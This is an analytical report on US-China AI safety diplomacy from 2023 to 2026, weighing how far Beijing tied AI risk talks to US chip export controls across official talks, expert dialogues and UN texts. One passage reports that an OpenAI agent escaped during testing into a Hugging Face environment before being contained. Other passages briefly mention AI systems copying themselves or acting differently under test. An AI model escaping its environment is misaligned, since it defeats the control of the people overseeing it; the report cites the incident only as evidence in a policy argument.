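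The agreement between McGuire's and Singer's accounts is weaker corroboration than it looks. McGuire was well placed to know what happened. He was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the NSC from 2022 to 2024, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, and so worked in the same office as Chhabra. But he does not say that he was in Geneva, and he tells the story to argue for a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter controls. Singer names no source and may have heard the story from the same circle of former officials. Both men wrote two years after the talks, just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

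Both governments reported that China's science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and internet regulator took part, so the Chinese delegation did not consist only of diplomats. It may still have lacked technical knowledge. Chinese ministries have international departments whose staff spend their careers in negotiations, and neither government named the delegates below the chairs, so it is unclear whether the ministries sent these staff or engineers.

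McGuire and Singer's claim about the chairs is better supported. Yang was responsible for overall relations with the United States, whereas Center and Chhabra both worked on technology. But the two Americans were policy officials, and one was from the State Department, so the United States had sent diplomats too. The technical experts must have been among the other delegates. Some may have come from the Commerce Department, which housed both the new US AI Safety Institute and the export control office.

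The White House's own readout also suggests that the Chinese did more than complain. The day after the meeting, the White House reported that the two sides had "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". The Chinese ministry likewise wrote that both sides had presented their views of the risks and what they were doing about them. The discussion may have been very thin despite this polite wording, but the White House could have described it less generously.

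Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blames both governments. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Hass does not say that he was there either. His account fits the different descriptions of the talks after Woodside. However, Han reported several conversations about the agenda, so the diplomats had prepared but had apparently not settled what the meeting was for. They may have kept the third item vague to avoid arguing about it.

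How much one can infer about Chinese motives depends on what Beijing thought it had agreed to discuss. If it understood that the meeting was only about extreme risks, raising the controls looks like an attempt to exploit American concern. If it had agreed to a general meeting on AI, it was natural to put the head of the America department in charge, bring the economic ministries and complain about the main American policy on Chinese AI. Singer partly accepts the second reading when he writes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations", but McGuire does not consider it.

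*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), an analysis China-US Focus published a month after the meeting, says that Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology and proposed considering joint AI research and development projects instead. It gives no source for this. The claim is plausible, since the American official had ruled out both subjects at the press briefing before the talks, but an analyst could also have inferred it from that briefing.

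No Chinese delegate appears to have given a public account of the talks. The nearest substitute is commentary in the Global Times from two scholars who did not take part. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University said that Chinese representatives had pointed out America's "inappropriate actions" because China wanted stable relations and AI that benefits everyone. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did not expect American hardliners to change, but said that China still hoped to cooperate. These comments show that Beijing wanted its public to see the protest as part of responsible diplomacy rather than a reason to stop talking.

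### Why there was no second round under Biden

At first both governments said they wanted to continue the talks. In early June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in further dialogue, China-US Focus reported. The two countries could, for example, compare how they were aligning the most advanced AI systems with human values.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went to Beijing in late August for talks with Wang Yi. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Wang also urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade and technology, but he did not make this a condition for the second round.

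Sullivan gave the American account at a press conference on 29 August, which the White House published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). He said the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". When a reporter asked about technology restrictions, he described a "vigorous give-and-take" in which the Chinese had repeated in private what they said in public. He had defended the controls as a small yard with a high fence. Meanwhile, the Americans were negotiating with Dutch and Japanese officials over further limits on China's ability to make advanced chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024).

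The second round never took place, and neither government publicly explained why. The two countries did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter from AI Safety in China.

Beijing may have held back because of the controls. The phrase "at an appropriate time" set no date, and Chinese officials could see that more restrictions were coming. But there is no public evidence that they demanded relief first. A month before Sullivan's visit, they had openly suspended arms control talks over Taiwan, which showed they were willing to announce such a step when they wanted to put pressure on Washington.

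The timing is a simpler explanation. Sullivan visited ten weeks before the American presidential election, and China had little reason to put effort into a new round with a government that was about to leave. The Americans also had other priorities. When a Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve by January, he named drug enforcement and contacts between the two militaries, but not AI. The first round had produced little, so neither side had a strong reason to hurry. The controls probably made the talks less attractive to Beijing, but that is far from a Chinese refusal to hold them.

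Harjani warned in May 2024 that a new Trump administration might suspend the dialogue. Trump did not agree to restart it until his visit to Beijing two years later, so the US was also partly responsible for the gap.

### Lima, November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces. The State Department had been pressing China to make such a statement since before the Geneva talks.

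Sullivan told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had said this together, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). A reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign a document with a similar commitment in Seoul that autumn, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but said the two countries now had an agreement that they did not have at Woodside.

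The Geneva talks may have helped produce the agreement. AI Safety in China credits them with it, and The Japan Times had reported that the two sides shared a concern about nuclear war. But the link is weak. Zhao had told Han before the talks that he did not expect the delegates to discuss military uses in depth. He also said that Chinese specialists supported keeping humans in control, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. If so, the decisive change was probably within the leadership, not among the mid-level officials who had met in Geneva.

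Xi continued to criticize the controls in Lima. In his opening remarks, he said that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the private discussion that followed, he named "China's development right" as one of four red lines that Washington must not challenge, along with Taiwan, democracy and human rights, and China's political system. In this context, the right meant access to the advanced technology China needs for semiconductors and AI, according to The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024).

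Sullivan said there was "nothing surprising" in Xi objecting to the controls again, because Chinese officials "at all levels" had done so in public and in private. Biden again defended the policy. Sullivan said the administration would support it until the end of its term and urge its successors to keep it.

The red line was two years old. Xi had listed the same four red lines when he met Biden in Bali in 2022, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's summary published the day after the Lima meeting. The Bali meeting took place weeks after the first big US chip export rules. Washington had since tightened those rules, but China had still agreed to AI talks, attended them and accepted the nuclear statement, which suggests that the red line was not an ultimatum.

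The spokesperson's summary is also the clearest evidence of how Beijing arranged the two issues. It lists AI risk and the nuclear statement under the common understandings the presidents had reached. It lists American suppression of Chinese technology later, among the differences, with Taiwan and the South China Sea. The summary does not make progress on AI risk conditional on the controls.

China gave Washington a commitment on AI that it had wanted for months, and got no relief on chips. Sixteen days later, the United States announced its new controls on high-bandwidth memory. This is further evidence against the view that Beijing would discuss AI risk only in exchange for concessions on chips. The evidence is not very strong, because the commitment required China to give up little. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and McGuire argues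 that the agreement is not a template for harder ones that would limit China's development of AI. Beijing might well have asked for something in return if the commitment had been to let foreigners inspect its models.

### A protest or a request

The Chinese readout of the Geneva talks is grade 1 (a protest for the record) on the scale of linkage. The ministry stated China's position on US "restrictions and suppression" but did not ask for anything. Xi complained more strongly about technology denial at Woodside, in the April call and in Lima, and at Woodside he also asked for relief. But he did not tie any of these remarks to AI safety, so they do not raise the grade.

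There is a reasonable case for grade 2, a request to discuss the controls. The Chinese delegates could raise them under the third agenda item, and if China-US Focus is right, they asked for changes. However, that item gave both sides a chance to speak without promising further discussion, and the claim that the Chinese asked for changes has no named source. Grade 1 is the safer reading, though what delegates said in the room quite possibly met grade 2.

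China's actions do not fit grade 3, a precondition for talks. Its officials came to Geneva after the US government had said the controls were not negotiable, and three months later they agreed in principle to come back.

Only Singer hints at an offer to trade (grade 4). He writes that a "chips for safety" deal was "rejected in 2024", but does not say who proposed it or whether it was proposed in Geneva. Neither readout mentions a Chinese safety commitment offered in return for something, and McGuire, who has every reason to mention such an offer, recalls only complaints.

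## Meetings of experts and the arguments of Chinese scholars

Singer, who wrote of a rejected "chips for safety" deal without saying who had proposed it, also convenes unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American AI experts. Such meetings, known as Track 2, would be a natural place to test such a bargain, because either government can disown what the participants say. The United States has used them this way before. China cut off military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The Biden administration floated ideas at Track 2 meetings for restoring those contacts before it negotiated through official channels, as Sarah Beran, its top China official at the time, recalled in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). In August 2025, Chinese officials also reportedly told outside experts in Washington that they wanted relief from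 export controls on memory chips.

None of the participants who have described the expert meetings on AI risk report a Chinese offer to trade safety commitments for chips, and most hardly mention chips. But participants promise each other confidentiality and choose what to reveal, so their silence is weak evidence that no offer was made. Chinese scholars have written more openly about the export controls under their own names.

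### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began one of the oldest of these dialogues in 2019. After a panel on AI at a Tsinghua conference that July, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre, and the two teams first met in October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in a joint webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). By January 2025 the teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online.

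Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, led the American team. The Chinese speakers at the webinar were Xiao, her colleague Dong Ting, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Xiao said the Chinese side could draw on nearly 30 experts.

The dialogue is about AI in national security, mostly weapons. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought the memos were among its most useful products. He argued that if each country believes the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. The teams also compiled a glossary and played through scenarios in which an AI weapon causes an accident. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, made sure the weapon could have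 belonged to either country.

By the spring of 2024 the two teams agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi made the same commitment in Lima that November. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR that the commitment was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue". Participants in such talks have reason to overrate their influence, but the two teams did agree on the principle before the official delegations first met in Geneva.

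Brookings's published accounts of the dialogue do not list export controls among its subjects. It is unclear whether the organisers excluded them or had other priorities. The teams worked for several years before publishing anything and have not released minutes, so a Chinese participant may well have complained about the controls without any outsider hearing of it.

Xiao said at the webinar that new sanctions had made it harder to hold the dialogue, but that the teams had kept going. They held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024, four months after Washington tightened the chip rules, and planned to meet there again in February 2025, two months after Washington imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory. The dialogue was still running in mid-2026. In a Brookings podcast that summer, the American participant R. David Edelman said that it rested on mutual interest rather than mutual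 trust.

### The series that met in Thailand

Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. Shanahan and an anonymous former senior US official described the meeting in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. DefenseScoop does not name the convener or any Chinese participant, so it is unclear how close the Chinese side was to its government.

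The "Track 2" series may also have been closer to Track 1.5, because a Chinese official may have taken part. The former official recalled an argument about acceptable error rates in which "a Chinese official" suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the harm would be "one dead American". The former official thought the man might have been joking.

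This group began discussing AI around 2018. It worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then on standards for testing them. One problem was how a country could prove that its weapon had killed a foreign pilot by accident. The Americans hoped to finish the testing standards in Thailand and then turn to chemical and biological weapons designed with the help of AI.

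Neither American mentioned export controls. Both were proud of the agenda they described, so they had little reason to report a quarrel about trade, and no Chinese participant has publicly given their own account. But the former official did discuss the "dead American" remark, so he was not hiding every unpleasant moment.

### The company meetings in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that Western AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the story, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy specialists, and that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, convened the meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War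 US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The large Chinese AI companies did not attend.

Participants said they had discussed the risks of AI and ways to encourage spending on safety research. The organisers had briefed the American, British and Chinese governments beforehand. Il Sole 24 Ore mentions the US chip controls only as background and does not indicate that anyone discussed them.

The second meeting took place in the month when Washington extended the chip rules, so someone probably mentioned them informally. But the subject was unlikely to get much attention, because the Chinese companies that most wanted American chips were absent, and the Western companies that attended bought chips themselves and had no power to license exports.

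### A dialogue that put chips on the agenda

Experts do discuss the controls at meetings about the economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund, run a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy. Its eighth round, in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, covered semiconductors, AI and wireless networks. The two delegations set out their points of agreement in *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

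China's delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits, and Li Wei, an executive in the silicon wafer business. Chinese participants described Beijing's controls on rare earths as a response to the American controls on chips. Both delegations recommended that the two governments replace broad restrictions with permits for chips that do not affect national security. They also wanted a joint technical body to clarify the licensing criteria and set up a way for companies to get off the control lists.

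In another chapter, on AI safety, the delegations asked the two governments to open talks on AI safety and security and to work on compatible testing methods. They felt "some urgency" about this. They also proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The leading laboratories would take part, and the dialogue would not be "subject to bilateral pressures".

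This is the best evidence that Chinese experts can press for changes to the chip controls without making AI safety depend on them. The semiconductor executives could have asked for a link between the two chapters, but the Chinese delegation endorsed the aim of insulating talks on loss of control from disputes like the one over chips. However, the text is a compromise with an American delegation and the discussions were off the record, so a Chinese participant may have proposed a link that the Americans struck out.

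### The argument about trust

In print, Chinese scholars make three arguments about the controls. One is that the controls destroy the trust on which work on AI safety depends. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) bases this argument on the "security dilemma", a concept the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state takes measures to protect itself, another state that cannot be sure of its intentions feels threatened and takes measures of its own. Both end up less secure, though neither wanted a conflict.

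Xiao applies this to AI. The United States tightens export controls in the name of its own security, and China sees an attempt to contain its AI industry and deny it a "legitimate right to technological progress". The resulting mistrust, she writes, has "severely narrowed the space for dialogue". She concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward".

The concept does not fit the chip controls well, because Washington is open about wanting to slow China down and China has not misread the policy. The two countries have a real conflict of interest over chips, which better communication would not remove.

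The best reply is that rivals can make agreements without trust. Edelman pointed out in the Brookings podcast that the United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War. A commentary on the website China-US Focus says that "strategic mutual trust" on AI is unrealistic at present, but recommends limited technical cooperation, such as sharing information about accidents and agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses. Events of the past few years support this view, since the Brookings–Tsinghua teams kept meeting under successive rounds of controls and the two presidents still reached their nuclear statement.

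Xiao's argument is stronger where one government has to believe something it can't check. The former official in the Thailand group said that in a tense relationship "nobody's going to believe" a claim that a deadly strike was an accident. Governments that use a channel for reporting AI incidents will face the same difficulty. But Taiwan, espionage and much else also cause distrust between Washington and Beijing, so lifting the chip controls would not make such a claim credible.

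Ten months later, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) asked for much less. She wrote that official talks would need only "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that it would help if the governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". She also faulted Beijing for not publicly setting out what it wanted from the renewed talks, which left Washington to shape the agenda.

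Xiao's request seems easy for Washington to grant, since it concerns the timing of new controls and leaves the old ones in place. But if talks were regular, most weeks would fall shortly before a dialogue. If American officials delayed new rules before every round, Beijing could hold up controls simply by scheduling meetings. The officials could reduce this problem by promising a short pause with a fixed end date, but Xiao does not discuss these details.

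Chinese scholars also disagree about which way American policy is moving. After the May 2026 summit, a commentary from Fudan University described the chip controls as shifting from blanket restriction towards selective approval. In September Xiao wrote that Washington was expanding its export controls. Both views had some basis, because the United States was approving some H200 sales while threatening Chinese AI companies with new sanctions. Scholars' estimates of how much trust the controls destroy therefore depend partly on which measures they consider.

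### The argument about a divided research community

The second argument is that the controls divide the scientists and engineers who would have to do the safety work. Xiao wrote in 2025 that the fragmentation of global technology was complicating cooperation and raising the risk that people would lose control of AI. In an April 2026 newspaper commentary, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao warned that treating technology mainly as a security matter would break it up into "competing blocs".

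She does not spell out every step, but her reasoning seems to be as follows. When Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they build their own chips and software. Engineers in each country then know less about the systems used in the other. This makes it harder to agree on common tests, and a dangerous flaw that one country discovers may go unnoticed in the other.

The growing separation of Chinese and American researchers could become a serious problem, but most of the American measures that cause it are not chip controls. In her September 2026 article, Xiao says that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and she wants them to be able to join technical discussions without fearing trouble the next time they travel. The digital economy delegations likewise asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to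 get conference visas. The United States could make both changes without licensing any chip exports.

Joint research on AI governance intensified while cooperation between the two governments broke down, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student contest essay. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Engineers in the two countries were evidently still asking similar questions after more than three years of chip controls.

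Xiao's best example also supports this reply. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao cites the incident to show that countries need each other when AI fails, but it also shows that American engineers could use a Chinese model in an emergency while the chip controls were in force.

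A narrower version of the argument is harder to answer. The controls do not stop anyone from talking, but they could reduce safety work in China. Safety research on the most capable models needs a good deal of computing power, and a company that is short of chips may prefer to use them to improve its products. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a company that wanted to test its models would usually have enough.

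### The argument about restraint and access

The third argument is that a country can't fairly ask others for restraint while denying them access to the technology. Xiao comes close to making this argument in her April 2026 commentary. She writes that security is now also about "defining who gets access to advanced technologies, and under what conditions". She fears that security narratives will become "tools of exclusion", and that developing countries will have to choose between following a foreign company's rules and building their own systems, which is slow and expensive.

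On the day Trump's summit in Beijing opened, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, named reciprocity as her first principle for cooperation. China would exchange information on incidents and testing, she wrote, but would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange, AI Safety in China reported. Her condition concerns who writes the safety rules. She does not ask for chips, and neither she nor Xiao writes that China should refuse safety commitments until it gets them.

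Still, what they say can be extended into a stronger argument. If both countries agreed to limit the power of their AI models while the United States kept its best chips from China, the Americans would stop near the front and the Chinese would stop behind them, with less chance of catching up. A Chinese official could say that such an agreement makes American superiority permanent. China made a similar argument at the UN based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

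In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank sought access to an American AI model, rather than to chips, at an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore. The representative pressed Anthropic to let China use Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had not released it to the public. Anthropic refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. Nothing in the report suggests that the representative offered a safety commitment in return.

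Most of the cooperation now under discussion does not require restraint, which is the best answer to the argument about access. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on subjects such as testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These could make both countries' AI safer without binding limits on either, he said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage, partly because the necessary data do not exist.

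Experts can also choose subjects that give away little. In *Topics for Track IIs*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends safety methods with low "capabilities externalities", meaning methods that make an AI system safer without teaching a rival how to make it more powerful. Its examples include ways to detect dangerous behavior and ways to keep a system from seeking excessive influence. A country that lags behind gives up nothing by discussing these methods, and it doesn't need the latest chips to benefit from them.

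Singer, arguing from the American side, thinks Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety and limit talks to how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks China should want such talks for its own protection, because a terrorist with a dangerous model threatens China as well as the United States. He doesn't mention that selling China more chips would also help it build more powerful models sooner, increasing the risks that China would be promising to guard against.

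These replies work well against a refusal to talk, but less well against a refusal to accept limits on training or foreign inspections, because those measures would hurt the weaker country more. If negotiations ever reach that stage, American officials will need a better argument than shared danger. But China weakened its own case by holding up the H200 chips, since a government that wanted access above all would have let them in.

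### Chinese experts who would talk anyway

Several Chinese experts have called for safety talks without asking for anything on chips in return. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged China and the United States to resume their AI dialogue. Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. On the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, argued that only the two countries had the resources to lead the world towards effective AI governance. AI Safety in China collected these views and noted that they were not official policy.

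Sun Chenghao, who works with Xiao at the Tsinghua centre, has tried to build on what the governments have already agreed. Soon after the official Geneva talks, Sun and Zhang suggested in China Daily that the two countries add AI governance to their existing dialogues. In *AI Competition and Consensus*, a video interview from January 2026, Sun (2026) acknowledged concerns over technology controls but stressed the two countries' common interests. That May he proposed that Britain, France and Russia join the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. He also wanted detailed procedures to support the commitment, because he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) observed that the two countries had made progress on AI even as their technological rivalry intensified.

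At the 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying said that governments had spent years discussing how states should behave in cyberspace, but accused each other of breaking the rules because they could rarely verify what anyone had done. He expected AI safety to be easier because it is more technical and no country wants to lose control of its systems. This directly challenges the argument about trust, though Lu did not present it that way. He may be too hopeful, since a government can hide a failed safety test at least as easily as a cyberattack.

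Xiao herself belongs partly in this group. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" and complained that it viewed AI too much in terms of containment. But she did not ask it to lift the controls first, and she recommended more expert dialogues, contacts about AI incidents and joint discussions of testing. She and Sun differ mainly in emphasis. She treats the controls as an obstacle that the governments should reduce, while he puts more weight on extending what the governments have achieved despite the controls.

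American participants have noticed a similar attitude in private. Shanahan told NPR in September 2026 that the Chinese side sees itself as the underdog in AI, but that he was hearing for the first time that AI was "too important not to have these dialogues". Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy who attended several meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, found a shared sense of vulnerability despite the friction over chips.

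This evidence probably overstates how widely Chinese elites support safety talks. Scholars who dislike such dialogues are less likely to join them, and those who write in English for foreign readers have reason to sound cooperative. Tsinghua's centre also has an interest in continuing the meetings it organises. Yet the same scholars openly criticise the controls, so politeness alone can't explain why they don't make talks conditional on changes to the controls.

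Chinese and Western scientists have reached their most far-reaching agreements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that produces joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for developers to show that their most advanced systems were safe before release. None of these proposals depends on a change in the chip controls. The Chinese signatories were therefore willing to support strict limits on AI while the controls remained, though this does not mean that they accept the controls, since scientists who need a consensus tend to avoid subjects that would divide them.

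### How tightly the experts tie chips to safety

The public accounts of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the Thailand series and the company meetings in Geneva do not report that anyone raised the controls as an issue for discussion, so they give no basis for grading these meetings on the scale of linkage. The digital economy delegations did ask their governments to discuss the controls, but through a separate technical body. If they had asked for this discussion in the AI safety talks, it would have been grade 2, a request to discuss the controls.

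Xiao's 2025 article is a protest for the record (grade 1). In her September 2026 article, she goes a little further and asks Washington to hold back new restrictions just before a dialogue. This is closest to grade 2. It is not a precondition (grade 3), because she does not say that China should stay away if Washington ignores her. Nobody in these meetings or articles is known to have offered a trade (grade 4). In Singapore, a Chinese participant asked directly for American technology, but the request was for a model, Mythos, rather than chips, and the reports mention no offer in return.

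## Chinese statements on AI at the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

China's diplomats at the United Nations have been more persistent than Chinese scholars, who have seldom asked American experts for concessions on chips, at least on the record. Since 2023 the diplomats have objected to technology denial in most of their major speeches and documents on AI, usually without naming chips or the United States. How strongly they word the objection depends largely on whether other governments have to agree to the text.

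### The Security Council's first debate on AI

The UN Security Council first debated AI on 18 July 2023, at Britain's invitation. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that terrorists or states could use AI to kill on a horrific scale, and he welcomed calls for a new UN body to govern it. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the members that they could not regulate AI sensibly without reliable ways to test it.

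At a UN Security Council meeting in 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, set out five principles for AI. Under safety, he said that people must always be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", and he asked for testing throughout the life of an AI system. Under a separate principle, fairness, he said that certain developed countries were seeking "technological hegemony" and acting "to maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries", according to the meeting record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023). He also accused them of forming "exclusive small clubs".

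Zhang did not name the countries he meant, but the first big US chip controls were nine months old, and his audience can have had little doubt. More importantly, he kept the complaint separate from safety, treating technology denial in 2023 as a question of who gets the benefits of AI. Chinese diplomats later argued that it makes AI more dangerous.

The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke next and did not mention export controls. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", which was presumably aimed at China. The delegations in Geneva had much the same exchange ten months later.

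### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, still China's main statement on the subject, at a forum in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023. The forum was for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) asked Guterres to circulate the text to the General Assembly. Governments can have almost any statement circulated. Circulation gives it a UN document number but does not mean that other states have agreed to it.

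Much of the Initiative is about risk. China proposes testing AI systems according to how dangerous they are, keeping them under human control and preventing terrorists from using them. It also says that every country, large or small, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

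At the UN, "unilateral coercive measures" is critics' usual term for sanctions that a country imposes without the Security Council's approval. The Initiative comes closest to mentioning chips in its reference to the supply chain. The United States had tightened its chip rules on 17 October, the day the forum opened, and the Global Times reported the two events together. But the Initiative was probably not a response to the new rules, because Chinese ministries would have needed more than a day to agree on such a text, and Zhang had used most of its ideas in July.

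ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argues that China borrowed the language of British and American safety proposals while giving priority to protecting its sovereignty and access to AI. This describes the complaint fairly, but China did not make its safety proposals depend on access. Two weeks after the forum, with the new chip rules already announced, it signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the British government's Bletchley Park summit.

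### What survived in resolution 78/311

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. It passed by consensus, meaning no state asked for a vote. The South China Morning Post reported that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it (Razdan, *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*).

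China could write the Initiative alone, but it needed other governments to accept the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The two texts deal with many of the same subjects:

| Subject | China's Initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What countries are due | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | "equal opportunities", while respecting intellectual property |
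| Pressure by other states | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | Concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI |
| Trade | Opposes disruption of the AI supply chain | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Sharing technology | AI available to the public "under open-source terms" | Transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms" |
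| Role of the UN | An international institution to govern AI | A coordinating role in development cooperation |

Each change makes the text easier for an exporting country to accept. If a country has a right to develop AI, others may have a duty not to obstruct it, but an "opportunity" creates no such duty. If technology is transferred only "on mutually agreed terms", its owner can refuse to transfer it.

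The line about international law comes closest in the resolution to criticizing export controls. It resembles a sentence in the UN's 2030 development agenda, accepted by all members in 2015, that urges states to avoid economic measures that break international law or the UN Charter. A government under sanctions can read the line as condemning those sanctions, while the United States can read it as not applying to its export controls, which it considers lawful. China had used a similar condition in resolution 76/234, its 2021 text on peaceful uses of technology.

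The resolution's preamble limits it to the non-military domain. The official US reason for restricting chips is that they would benefit China's armed forces, so a US official could also argue that the resolution doesn't apply to the controls.

The phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment was already in the American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the Assembly adopted in March 2024, as Russia's ambassador later pointed out. American diplomats could therefore hardly object to it in July 2024. The phrase sounds more Chinese than American. Zhang had asked for an "open, inclusive, just and non-discriminatory environment" for science and technology in July 2023, and Beijing had demanded something similar for years on behalf of companies such as Huawei. China joined the sponsors of the American text at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly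 Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). It may have obtained the phrase in return, though there is no public evidence of this.

### Why China accepted the milder text

The draft that the UN General Assembly circulated on 25 June had 28 sponsors, half of them African and none Western. Its wording was already essentially the same as the final resolution's, so any bargaining took place earlier. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations among member states. What China first asked for is unclear. It may have sought stronger language and failed to get it, or started with a mild text because it knew what would pass.

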